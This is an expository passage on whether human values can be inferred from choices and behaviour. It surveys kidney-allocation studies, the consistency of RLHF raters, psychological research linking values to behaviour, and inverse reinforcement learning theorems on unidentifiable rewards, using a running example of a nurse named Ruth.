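Interviews can supply some of the missing reasons. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 Americans about how hospitals should allocate kidneys. The interviewers first asked which facts about a patient should count, then presented three pairs of patients and asked participants to decide between them and explain why. Two of the pairs had produced unstable answers in the ten-session study.

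Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while they were reasoning aloud. Two revised their view of whether dependants should matter when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Another had said that a patient's ability to work should not count, then found that it influenced their decision "even though I said that shouldn't matter", because it seemed to indicate how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. Six participants were unsure of their judgements, and some said that more information about the patients might change their answers.

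The participant who reconsidered working hours seems to have already cared about quality of life and noticed, while looking at a particular case, that working hours might be a sign of it. A learner that saw only the choices might instead infer that the participant had started to value productivity. The interviews don't show whether the two people who reconsidered dependants had made a similar discovery or had changed their underlying values.

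Participants also used rules that would be difficult to recover from choices. One considered whether a patient had dependants but not how many, because losing a parent was terrible whether there was one child or two. Others ignored small differences in waiting time, or gave the difference more weight when the patients were otherwise similar. Many existing models give each feature a fixed weight and add up the results, so a person who applied one of these rules consistently could appear inconsistent under these models.

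### What raters' scores mean

Developers who use RLHF collect judgements in much the same way, usually without asking anyone the same question twice. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some of these judgements aren't preferences. They sort raters' responses into four types and illustrate them with cases where one person scored the same chatbot reply differently on a 100-point scale.

| Type of response | What the rater is doing | Example |
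|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answering without any preference | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | Judging by whatever stands out at the time | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | Misreading the reply or misunderstanding the task | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 |
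| Genuine preference | Expressing a real view, which may be unsettled | A reply that agreed with a political opinion scored 63 and 85 |

Four proposed tests aim to distinguish genuine preferences from other responses. A rater with a genuine preference should give similar scores to the same item at different times, to different wordings of it, and to the same options in a different order. Their scores for different items that involve the same value should also be consistent. However, someone who passes every test may still be answering a different question from the one the developer meant. For example, one rater might always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

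Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether people's ratings of chatbot replies in the PRISM dataset were stable over time. They found 136 pairs of similar exchanges in which the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points. But the chatbot's replies were identical in only 65 of these pairs, and in the others the person may have rightly preferred one reply. Of the 44 pairs with the same prompt, reply and chatbot, the researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

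These proportions don't show how common each type is among all ratings, because the researchers examined only inconsistent ones. The classification also depended on their judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the exchange. They decided that nobody could have one about a greeting, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings and other routine exchanges as non-attitudes. They acknowledge that they can't observe what a rater was thinking, and that an absent preference can look exactly like a very unstable one.

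The test of wording used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. Three pairs of requests asked for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's scores for the two versions were more than 30 points apart. The figure was 5% for questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives and 24% for requests to tamper with a nuclear reactor. One person gave the two reactor requests scores of 100 and 0. The average scores for those requests also differed, at 80 and 65, so hiring more raters wouldn't remove the effect. But only one researcher judged which requests were equivalent. One reactor request was about ignoring alarms and the other was about suppressing automatic shutdown, and a thoughtful rater might think one more dangerous than the other.

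### The 18.6% figure

In the paper, removing the more inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The researchers grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided the variation in each person's scores within a theme by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores. They counted raters with a high ratio as inconsistent. The ratio doesn't measure whether people contradicted themselves about the same request.

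This measure can penalise careful judgement. Someone who gives a score of 5 to a question about how schools store grades and 95 to a request for a particular child's personal details will look less consistent on the theme of privacy than someone who gives every privacy question about 60. But requests within a theme differ in how harmful they are, so their scores should vary somewhat.

The verdicts came from simulated panels of five raters, with 50 points as the threshold for harm. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores that were 13 points higher on average, so removing the other half makes the panels stricter as well as more consistent. Strictness alone could reverse many verdicts. An appendix lists 17 reversals when the panels drew only on the more consistent half and 11 when they drew only on the less consistent half, but it does not explain how these counts relate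 to the 18.6%. The result shows that verdicts from small panels depend heavily on who is rating. It is much weaker evidence that the discarded ratings were meaningless, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether discarding them would produce a better reward model.

### Practice, probabilities and near ties

Defenders of stable preferences could reply that answers settle with practice. Perhaps people improvise their first few answers, then work out a policy and follow it. The larger kidney study offers some support, since the people with the steadiest answers came to use fewer features. But the researchers point out that tired people also simplify. Participants also had no feedback to learn from, because the patients were imaginary. Ruth gets feedback when she misses a play and discovers how much she minds, so her preferences about overtime may settle in a way that opinions about hypothetical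 kidneys don't.

A stronger reply is that the probability of each choice can stay fixed while the choices themselves vary. The kidney studies used a standard model in which the chance of choosing patient A depends on *d*, the gap between the scores the person gives the two patients:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

A gap of 4.6 gives a probability of 99%, and a gap of 1.8 gives about 86%. These are close to the average stability figures for the two pairs in the table of patients. So someone whose weights never changed could be nearly perfectly consistent on one pair and noticeably inconsistent on the other. A learner could still recover the weights from enough answers, and the inconsistency would help because it shows how close the decision was.

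In the larger kidney study, agreement between models fitted to different sessions fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). Fixed probabilities would produce no such decline, so it suggests some drift on top of the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who prefers one answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning. But they object that a rater who responds to the order or wording of the options could produce the same 75%, and a model that treats all variation as noise would not distinguish the two raters.

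Researchers also pick hard cases on purpose. Boerstler and colleagues chose their controversial pairs because they expected people to disagree about them, so the 12% to 14% instability they found is weak evidence of how often people would reverse an ordinary decision. They add that someone who is indifferent between two patients can choose differently on different days while following the same policy. That person loses little by their own standards if a machine picks either patient, although the choice matters to the patients. Near ties are still a problem for the learner, because they are the most informative cases about exactly where a person draws the line.

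### Values or trade-offs?

Over these two weeks, people mostly changed their answers when the considerations conflicted, and they did so more often the closer those considerations came to balancing. They hardly ever changed their answers when almost everything favoured the same patient. If their values had been unstable, we would expect changes in these cases too. For example, someone who stopped caring about years of life should sometimes have favoured the patient with five years to gain over the one with 20. These results are evidence against precise trade-offs that a learner could read from a single answer, but much weaker evidence against the stability of the values being traded.

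The clear cases are a fairly weak test of values, because so many features favoured the same patient that a person could have stopped caring about one of them and still made the same decision. Also, none of these studies measured participants' broader values before and after. The best evidence that broader values last comes from the panel studies, which found that rankings of values mostly drift slowly over the years.

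It is harder to say whether the trade-offs themselves are unstable. Fixed weights and noisy choices could explain most of the variation in the kidney studies, but the interviews and the wording experiments suggest that some of it comes from people noticing different things on different occasions. A learner can average out noise by asking the same question many times. If the answer depends on what a person notices, the learner also needs to know which considerations the question brought to mind, and to decide which version of the question should count.

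## How well values and behaviour predict each other

The kidney experiments recorded decisions about imaginary patients, but a machine that learns from behaviour would mostly have data on real acts, such as what people buy and when they leave work. Psychologists have long studied how such acts relate to values. They usually measure people's values with a questionnaire and then check whether the scores predict what those people do, whereas the machine would have to infer the values from the acts.

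### From values to reported behaviour

Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, compared people's values with their behaviour in common, recurring situations. Stimulation and tradition were strongly linked to the behaviours that express them. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately linked, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally. Young and West (2010), in *Do 'good values' lead to 'good' health-behaviours?*, report that the strongest of these correlations, for totals over several behaviours, were above 0.62. Benevolence is the value that people in most countries rate highest, so what matters most to a typical person may be among the hardest things for a learning system to infer from their behaviour.

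Bardi and Schwartz suggest that norms explain the weak links between values and behaviour. If nearly everyone keeps promises to friends because others expect it, promise-keeping can't separate people who care deeply about their friends from people who don't. This explanation is plausible, but most tests have not supported it. *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) describes a test in four countries that supported it only in Italy, and another study that failed to replicate it. The paper's own study found no support for it either.

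The 532 participants came from 31 ethnic minorities, and about three-quarters were students. They rated 19 values and reported how often they had done each of 85 things in the past year. The correlation between a value and the matching behaviour ranged from 0.07 for freedom of action to 0.80 for not upsetting other people. Following rules was the most frequent of the 19 kinds of behaviour, so norms presumably favour it strongly, but its correlation with valuing rules was still 0.72.

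The highest figures overstate how well people's measured values predict their behaviour. They are correlations between latent factors, which estimate how strong the link would be without measurement error. A correlation of 0.80 means that one factor accounts for 64% of the variation in the other. But when Yang and colleagues predicted the same behaviour from people's scores on the value and their gender, they explained only 11% of the variation. Across the 19 kinds of behaviour, this figure ranged from 1% to 23%.

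They also didn't centre the ratings for these correlations. That may be why achievement behaviours correlated positively with all 19 values, even caring for others (0.30), which is on the opposite side of Schwartz's circle from achievement.

In both studies, the researchers asked about behaviours that were expected to express particular values. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) instead used an existing list of 209 everyday acts, from washing dishes to visiting a casino. The researchers asked 703 people in Poland how often they had done each act in the past year, and measured their values two weeks later. Praying correlated with tradition at 0.34, and buying a book correlated with freedom of thought at 0.32. Most of the correlations were much weaker. Nine of the 19 values, including both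 kinds of benevolence, had no clear set of acts associated with them. This is partly because the list contained few acts that involve work or close relationships.

These averages may understate the link for some people. Lee, Bardi and colleagues found in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* that a value was more closely related to self-reported behaviour among people who considered it important. A learner might therefore predict Ruth's behaviour better from the values she holds strongly than from those she barely cares about.

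### Reports, observations and choice tasks

All these figures depend on people's own reports of their behaviour. *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors, Values, and Moral Emotions in Four Countries* warns that values are more closely related to reported behaviour than to actual behaviour or other people's reports of it. Values are part of how people see themselves, and people like to appear consistent, so someone who has just rated tradition highly may remember more of the festivals they attended.

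Ratings from people who know the participant avoid some of this bias. Young and West describe how Bardi and Schwartz used ratings by partners or peers instead of participants' own accounts of their behaviour, and still found strong links between values and behaviour. The correlations are therefore unlikely to come only from people's wish to look consistent. However, a partner's rating is also an impression. Ruth's husband may rate her as more traditional than she acts because he has often heard her talk about tradition.

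Experimenters can instead watch people make choices. Heilman and Kusev, in *Personal Values Associated with Prosocial Decisions*, gave 63 adults a values questionnaire and a task in which they divided resources between themselves and someone else. Of the four higher-order groups of values, only self-transcendence correlated with more generous choices. This fits Schwartz's theory, but with 63 people, a true correlation of 0.3 could easily be measured as anything from 0.06 to 0.51.

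A weak correlation between a questionnaire and a choice task doesn't necessarily mean that people misdescribe themselves. A questionnaire asks Ruth to summarise years of her life, while a task may record a few decisions made in a few minutes. Suppose that both measure exactly the same thing, but the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.75 and the task has a reliability of 0.50. The highest correlation we could expect between them is

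√(0.75 × 0.50) ≈ 0.61

If the observed correlation were 0.20, noise could not explain the whole gap. The questionnaire and the task would have to be measuring partly different things, and we couldn't tell from the correlation alone which was closer to what Ruth values. We also can't assume that the task is right because it involves real choices. In the experiments with bets, for example, people often chose one bet but put a higher price on the other.

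### Values at 15 and smoking at 18

Most studies measure values and behaviour at about the same time, so the behaviour might have influenced the values. A teenager who starts smoking, for example, may come to resent the adults who object. Following people over time can help show which came first.

Young and West surveyed 2,196 pupils in and around Glasgow at age 15 and 1,256 of them again at 18 or 19. The pupils rated their agreement with 32 statements about values and society, which the researchers reduced to eight factors. At 15, opposition to authority was associated with more smoking and drug use, even after the researchers adjusted for religion, social class, family and other background characteristics.

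The links with later behaviour were much weaker. After adjusting for background and for whether pupils already used each substance at 15, only two of the 24 links between a value and a substance were statistically significant, and chance alone would be expected to produce one or two. One was between opposition to authority and weekly drug use. Pupils who scored one standard deviation higher on opposition to authority had 1.33 times the odds of using drugs weekly at 18 or 19, enough to raise a 13% chance to about 17%. By contrast, pupils who smoked regularly at 15 had about 17 times the odds of smoking regularly three or four years later.

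This comparison may understate how well values predict behaviour. If opposition to authority had led some pupils to start smoking at 14, adjusting for smoking at 15 would remove that effect. The researchers also adjusted for whether pupils called themselves risk-takers, although they suggest that this is a good proxy for valuing stimulation and hedonism. Even after all the adjustments, the odds of later weekly drug use were 3.3 times as high among pupils who said that "risk-taker" described them very well as among those who said it didn't describe them. One of the best predictors in the study may therefore have been a value that the researchers classified as a background factor.

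Still, the study suggests that someone's past behaviour is a better predictor than their values of whether they will do the same thing again. A machine might not need to learn values to forecast habits, but it would need them to predict decisions that no habit covers, such as whether Ruth would take a night shift if the school streamed the play.

### Predicting one act

Some psychologists, called situationists, argue that circumstances influence behaviour much more than lasting character traits do. They point out that measures of these traits seldom correlate above about 0.3 with behaviour on a single occasion. Ruth may value helping people, but if she is late for a shift, she might walk past a stranger she would have helped on her day off. An observer who saw only that moment would underestimate how much she values helping.

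In their second study, Skimina and colleagues prompted 374 mostly young Polish adults on their phones seven times a day for a week to report what they had been doing in the last 15 minutes. Participants reported 13,873 acts and classed 31% of them as imposed by another person or by circumstances. The researchers left these acts out because they assumed that imposed acts don't reflect a person's values. A learning system that observed only the behaviour would lack the information needed to leave them out.

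Defenders of lasting traits and values reply that one act is a poor measure of a person, just as one question is a poor measure of a value. The influence of particular situations tends to cancel out over many acts. If any two of a person's acts in some area of life correlate at 0.3, the formula for the reliability of a questionnaire also gives the reliability of a total over ten acts:

(10 × 0.3) / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 3.0 / 3.7 ≈ 0.81

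From ten occasions on which Ruth could have helped someone, we could therefore judge fairly accurately how helpful she is compared with other people. This is a good answer to the claim that people have no lasting dispositions, but it is less useful to a machine that has to predict what Ruth will do next, because her next act is still a single act with its own circumstances. The correlation between the total and the next act is the square root of the product of 0.3 and the total's reliability.

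| Acts observed | Reliability of the total | Correlation with the next act | Variation in the next act explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 9% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 24% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 29% |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.55 | 30% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten acts. Even a learner that had observed Ruth's whole life and measured her helpfulness exactly would leave 70% of the variation in her next act unexplained. If helpfulness follows a bell curve, it would correctly predict about 68% of the time whether that act would be more or less helpful than average, compared with 50% by guessing.

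The ceiling of 0.55 applies to a learner that adds up acts and ignores the situations they happened in. A better learner would also record whether Ruth was in a hurry, who was watching and what she would have to give up to help. Skimina and colleagues describe a theory that people express a trait only in situations that call for it. Someone who values benevolence, for example, would be especially sensitive to signs that others need help. On this view, some of the apparent inconsistency in Ruth's behaviour follows a pattern. A learner could find the pattern if it saw her often enough in each kind of situation, but the more finely it divided situations, the fewer examples it would have of each.

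### From behaviour to values

A machine has to infer values from acts. Correlations are the same in both directions, so the data on the 209 everyday acts also indicate how well it could do this. For each value, Skimina and colleagues combined the ten acts that correlated with it most strongly. These totals correlated with the values at 0.32 on average, and the highest correlations were 0.45, for tradition and freedom of thought. If scores follow a bell curve, a machine using a total with a correlation of 0.32 could correctly tell whether someone was above or below average on a value about 60% of the time. With a correlation of 0.45, it would be right about 65% of the time.

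Even these figures are probably too high, because the researchers used the same people to choose the ten acts and to calculate the totals. If none of the 209 acts were related to a value or to one another, the total for the ten that happened to correlate most strongly with that value among 703 people would still correlate with it at about 0.28. Many of the acts are in fact related to one another, which would lower the chance figure. But the weakest results, such as 0.25 for both face and tolerance, may be little more than chance. The results for tradition and freedom of thought are harder to attribute to chance.

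Some of the acts would leave digital traces that a company could collect. Among these, downloading music correlated with stimulation at 0.18, using eBay with achievement at 0.15, and online social networking with being dependable at −0.14. Each explains about 2% or 3% of the variation in the value. These figures suggest that knowing only how often someone uses a service gives little information about their values. A real digital record would contain much more detail, such as which music a person downloaded and what they wrote to their friends, so the figures do not show how much a machine could learn from one.

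The real-time study asked participants how important each of nine values had been to them during the activity they had just reported. The researchers then picked out the acts with unusually high ratings for each value. The table shows how these high ratings were divided among the values for six common activities.

| Activity | Most common goal | Second most common goal |
|---|---|---|
| Watching television | Enjoying oneself (49%) | Experiencing something new or exciting (16%) |
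| Travelling by vehicle | Avoiding danger (44%) | Helping a stranger (14%) |
| Preparing for school | Being better than others (43%) | Helping a stranger (14%) |
| Working | Helping a stranger (36%) | Doing what someone else expected (21%) |
| Cooking | Helping people one cares about (27%) | Gaining an advantage for oneself (18%) |
| Physical activity | Being better than others (20%) | Gaining an advantage for oneself (18%) |

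The 17 most common kinds of activity accounted for 2,793 of these high ratings. Always guessing the most common value for each activity would be right about 33% of the time, compared with about 15% for always guessing the most common value overall. A real learner would probably do worse, because this calculation uses the same ratings to choose the guesses and to score them, and leaves out acts that mattered less to people.

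Participants may have understood some of the items differently than the researchers intended. The researchers meant "gain some advantage for yourself" to measure the value of power over resources, but participants applied it to eating and sleeping, probably because both are good for them. The researchers also suspect that some participants who rated helping a stranger as a reason to prepare for school took it to mean doing what is expected of them.

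What matters to someone during an activity can also differ from what matters to them in general. In the first study, people who put more weight on their own safety tended to run or jog less (a correlation of −0.14). In the second study, when people rated avoiding danger unusually highly, they were most often travelling, and next most often doing physical activity. These findings are compatible. Cautious people may run less often, but anyone who runs beside a busy road has to think about cars. Some people may also exercise to protect their health. A learner that saw Ruth jogging could reasonably infer both that avoiding danger was on her mind and that she cared about safety slightly less than the average person.

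Correlations can also miss a value's influence altogether. Skimina and colleagues discuss acts that some people do because of one value and others because of an opposing one. When participants took part in creative hobbies, 20% of their high ratings went to helping people they cared about, 18% to being better than others and 17% to experiencing something new. One person may sing in a choir to support a friend, and another to be the best soloist. If about as many people sing for each reason, singing will correlate with neither value, even though both values lead people to sing.

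### A donation in public

*Applying Personal Values to Unveil Motivations Underlying Behaviors* proposes that researchers can learn about the motives for a behaviour from how the whole system of values relates to it. In the Polish study, for example, people who gave money to charity more often tended to put slightly more weight on the security of society and on tradition (both correlations were 0.13) and slightly less on pleasure (−0.12). The correlations were close to zero for both kinds of benevolence, and only 0.05 for concern with equality and justice. Most of the sample were Catholic, so some of these donations may have been church collections. These correlations describe donors on average and don't show why any particular person gave.

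Suppose Ruth gives £50 at a hospital fundraising dinner where the organiser reads out the donors' names. She may want to help the patients (universalism), look generous to her colleagues (face), or avoid disappointing the organiser, who is a friend (interpersonal conformity). Each reason corresponds to a different value in Schwartz's list of 19. Suppose also that a learner starts by treating the three reasons as equally likely, and assumes that each would lead her to give at such a dinner 80% of the time. After her donation, the three are still equally likely. Ten more donations at similar dinners would show that she gives reliably, but wouldn't help the learner distinguish between the reasons.

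An anonymous appeal the following month is more informative. Nobody will know whether she gives, so the learner expects a donation 70% of the time if she wants to help the patients, 10% if she wants to look generous and 20% if she wants to please her friend. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of each reason is its share of the total:

| Ruth's reason for giving | Before the appeal | If she gives anonymously | If she doesn't give |
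|---|---|---|---|
| Helping the patients | 33% | 70% | 15% |
| Looking generous | 33% | 10% | 45% |
| Pleasing her friend | 33% | 20% | 40% |

A learner could infer more here from one well-chosen observation than from any number of public dinners. If it only watches, it may never see the informative case, but it could create that case if it can ask questions or offer choices. It should also be careful about what it infers if Ruth doesn't give, because the same value can lead to many different acts. She may already have helped the patients by working an unpaid hour on the ward.

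The learner also needs the percentages for each reason before it can do the calculation. To estimate them from behaviour, it would need examples of people whose reasons for giving it already knew. It could ask people for their reasons, but it would then rely on their reports as well as their behaviour. Percentages from another country might not apply to Ruth, because people in different places express the same value through different acts.

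## What behaviour can and cannot reveal in theory

A learner that misreads Ruth's donation may not have seen enough of her life. Theorists set this problem aside by asking what a learner with unlimited data still couldn't work out. They call a reward function identifiable if such data would single it out. Behaviour alone doesn't single one out, because different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. Actions also don't show how rational the agent is, so a strong preference pursued carelessly looks like a weak one pursued carefully.

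### The setting

In the standard model, a state describes an agent's situation, and an action is something the agent can do there. The environment determines how likely each action is to lead to each next state. The agent's policy specifies what it does in every state. An optimal policy earns the highest total reward in the long run, where a reward that arrives *n* steps from now is multiplied by γⁿ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower γ means a less patient agent.

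Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from an agent's policy. Theorists often assume that the learner knows how the environment works and knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in states it rarely visits. Under these assumptions, any ambiguity that remains can't be due to missing observations.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Ng and Russell proved a theorem that describes every reward function under which a given policy is optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) restates it as a set of inequalities. A reward function explains the behaviour if and only if, in every state, following the policy is worth at least as much as taking any other action once and then returning to the policy.

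Suppose someone chooses cake over fruit once. If they chose optimally, we can infer only that their reward function R satisfies R(cake) ≥ R(fruit). Rewards of 1 and 0 fit, as do 100 and 99. Rewards of 0 and 0 also fit, because any choice is optimal for someone who cares about nothing.

Some of these differences are harmless. Amin and Singh prove that adding the same constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, leaves the optimal policies the same in every environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are therefore equivalent to 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1.

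Other differences matter, but watching the agent in more environments can resolve them. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square *x*. This behaviour fits a reward at *x* alone, but it also fits an additional, smaller reward at another square, *y*, that the agent collects whenever *y* lies on a shortest route. If an experimenter moves the walls so that *x* is 11 steps away and *y* is four, and the agent goes to *y*, then *y* must be rewarding too.

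The new maze also shows roughly how rewarding *y* is. If the agent stays wherever it ends up and has a discount factor of 0.9, *y* must be worth at least 0.9⁷ ≈ 48% as much as *x*, because the agent gives up the larger reward to arrive seven steps sooner. With a discount factor of 0.8, the minimum falls to 21%. The learner therefore needs to know how patient the agent is before it can interpret the detour.

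An experimenter with complete control over the environment could recover the reward function, apart from its scale and zero point. In Amin and Singh's method, the experimenter first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs. In every other state, the experimenter then offers the agent a choice between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. If the agent is indifferent when the chance of the best state is 30%, the current state is worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each experiment can test every state at once and halve the remaining uncertainty. With 100 states, about 24 experiments would be enough to estimate each state's value to within a thousandth.

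Nobody can rearrange a person's world like this, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could change a 10-by-10 grid only by building walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. A learner that saw a single maze misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5, even with the best of many combinations of maze and settings. They report that choosing further mazes to rule out as many reward functions as possible effectively reduced the error.

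### Why a new situation can expose the wrong reward

Much of this ambiguity doesn't matter if the machine acts only in the environment where it watched the agent. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an optimal agent's behaviour is enough to find the best policies in that environment, though usually not to rank the others. They also prove that no such guarantee holds once the environment changes.

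Suppose Ruth takes a bus that is on time 90% of the time. Perhaps she gets a reward of 10 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late, or perhaps she gets 9 for taking the bus, even if it is late. The bus is worth 9 on average either way, so she would behave identically. If cycling is worth 7 to her, she takes the bus. Then a new timetable makes the bus late half the time. Under the first reward function, the bus is now worth 5 and she should cycle, but under the second it is still worth 9 and she should keep taking it.

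Even a tiny change to the environment can matter, because the theorem allows extreme rewards. A reward of 1,009 for arriving on time and −8,991 for arriving late also averages 9. If the bus becomes only one percentage point less reliable, the average drops to −91. Skalse and Abate show that for every true reward function and any change, however small, another reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly but is arbitrarily close to completely wrong in the new environment. They prove a similar result for changes in the discount factor.

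These theorems describe what a learner can't rule out from behaviour alone. A sensible learner would reject the guess that Ruth has a −8,991 reaction to a late bus, but to do so it needs a prior idea of which rewards are plausible, which her behaviour didn't supply.

### Strong preferences and careless choices

Real people don't always choose the option they prefer, so many learners use a model of noisy choice. The kidney studies used a version of it in which only the gap between two scores mattered. The fuller version separates this gap into two parts:

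P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(R(A) − R(B))))

Here R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of the two options, and *b* measures how reliably the person picks the better one. If *b* is 0, the person chooses at random, and as *b* grows, they come closer to always picking the option with the higher reward. Researchers often call this model Boltzmann rationality.

Suppose Ruth chooses tea over coffee 73% of the time. Rearranging the formula gives

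*b*(R(tea) − R(coffee)) = ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1

Her choices determine only the product of the gap and *b*. The gap could be 1 with a *b* of 1, or 10 with a *b* of 0.1. Watching her choose between tea and coffee a million more times would give a more precise estimate of the 73%, but both explanations would still fit her choices equally well.

For one person whose *b* never changes, this is another harmless choice of units. Skalse and Abate prove that a learner with the wrong *b* still ranks every policy correctly in the environment where it learned, and that no other error in the noisy-choice model always preserves this ranking. If the learner only needs to identify the best actions, it can tolerate any error that leaves those actions the most likely ones.

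The ambiguity leads to errors when *b* varies. If Ruth is careful when rested (*b* = 2) and careless after a night shift (*b* = 0.5), a choice rate of 73% implies a gap of 0.5 in the first case and 2 in the second. A learner that assumed the same *b* throughout would treat the two preferences as equally strong.

Combining people's preferences raises the same difficulty. Ruth chooses a warm staff room over a cool one 95% of the time, so her product is about 2.9. Her colleague Tom chooses the cool room 73% of the time, so his is about 1. If they are equally careful, Ruth cares nearly three times as much as Tom does. If Tom's *b* is a sixth of Ruth's, he cares twice as much as she does. A machine that sets the thermostat to maximise their combined reward would keep the room warm in the first case and cool in the second, but it can't determine from the choice rates which case is true.

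As in the kidney studies, inconsistency can help the learner. With a *b* of 1, Ruth would choose tea 73% of the time if the gap was 1 and 98% if it was 4, but a perfectly consistent person would choose it every time in both cases.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, extend this contrast to people who are still discovering what they like, such as someone trying out different kinds of film. They first assume only that the viewer's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, and prove that a learning system can then, in general, recover at most the viewer's best option. Someone who eventually watches only thrillers, for example, might like them slightly more than comedies or far more.

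Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove, however, that counting choices recovers the rewards of a viewer who chooses noisily and whose estimates of each kind of film approach the truth. If the long-run shares are 60% thrillers, 30% comedies and 10% documentaries, and *b* is 1, thrillers are worth 0.69 more than comedies, and comedies 1.10 more than documentaries. If *b* is 2, both gaps halve. The choices don't reveal *b* or the sum of the rewards, so the method must be given both.

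### The cake-lover, the cake-hater and the creature of habit

So far, the learner has known that the agent is either optimal or noisily optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a pair (*p*, R), where R is a reward function and the planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality, biases and bad habits. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if *p*(R) = π, meaning that the planner produces exactly the observed behaviour when given R.

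Their first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner *p* satisfies *p*(R) = π. The proof takes *p* to be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Any behaviour is therefore compatible with any reward function.

Consider someone who always takes cake over fruit. At least three pairs fit:

| Person | Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit |
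|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | Picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-rational cake-hater | Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Creature of habit | Takes cake whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 |

Suppose three people always choose cake over fruit, but the first prefers cake, the second prefers fruit, and the third has no preference. A helpful machine should bring cake to the first, fruit to the second, and either to the third.

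Observing the person in more environments no longer helps, because each planner covers their behaviour in every situation. Suppose the cake is now across town, and the cake-lover's reward is 3 for cake and −1 for the walk. Fetching the cake is worth 2 to her, so she goes. The cake-hater's rewards have the opposite signs, so fetching it is worth −2 to him. He goes too, because he always chooses the worst option available. Any test that changes the cake-lover's behaviour will change his in the same way.

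Armstrong and Mindermann construct such pairs for any policy. The first combines a planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero for everything, like the creature of habit. The second combines a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does in each state and 0 for everything else. On this account, the person never makes a mistake. The third reverses both the planner and the rewards of the second, so the person always makes the worst possible choice. They call these pairs degenerate because each only restates the policy.

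### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference doesn't rule out the theory that a person who takes cake at every opportunity hates it, even though that explanation sounds contrived. They measure the complexity of a pair, meaning a set of preferences and a way of acting on them, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

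The argument has two steps. First, applying a compatible pair's planner to its reward function produces the policy. A program for the pair therefore becomes a program for the policy with one short extra instruction, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Second, another short instruction, such as "ignore the reward and do this", turns a program for the policy into a program for a degenerate pair. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any compatible pair can be.

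A preference for shorter programs gives little reason to reject the cake-hater explanation. If the pair (*p*, R) explains someone's behaviour, the pair with both the planner and the reward function reversed explains it too. Reversing them takes very little code, so the two programs have nearly the same length.

The word "nearly" matters because, under the usual way of weighting theories by simplicity, each extra bit halves a theory's probability, so a program 20 bits longer would be about a million times less likely. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the true rewards and their opposites are equally probable. But either one could need the longer program. "Pick the highest" and "pick the lowest" take equally long to write in most programming languages, and the program has to give each reward a sign anyway.

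The result also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair takes a single character to write and every other pair takes pages. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as applying a planner or reversing a sign, have short programs.

They also conjecture that the pair we would consider correct is much more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to include details such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle questions on which people disagree, such as which answer to a puzzle about gambles is rational. If the conjecture is right, a preference for simplicity would lead a learner away from the correct pair. The evidence is suggestive, but they don't prove the conjecture. Even if it is false,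 simplicity can't be relied on to pick the right pair.

### How badly a machine could do

Regret measures the cost of acting on the wrong reward function. It is the total reward the machine could have earned for the person minus what its policy actually earns. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a bound from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues. Whatever policy π the machine follows,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

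For any policy, there is some reward function under which it does at least half as badly as the worst policy could do under any reward function.

The cake example shows where the half comes from. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the maximum regret is 2, which results from serving fruit to someone for whom cake is worth 1 and fruit −1. A machine that always serves cake incurs the same regret if the rewards are reversed. If it tosses a coin, its average regret is 1 in either case, which is half the maximum. Any other odds would give a higher average regret for one of the two people.

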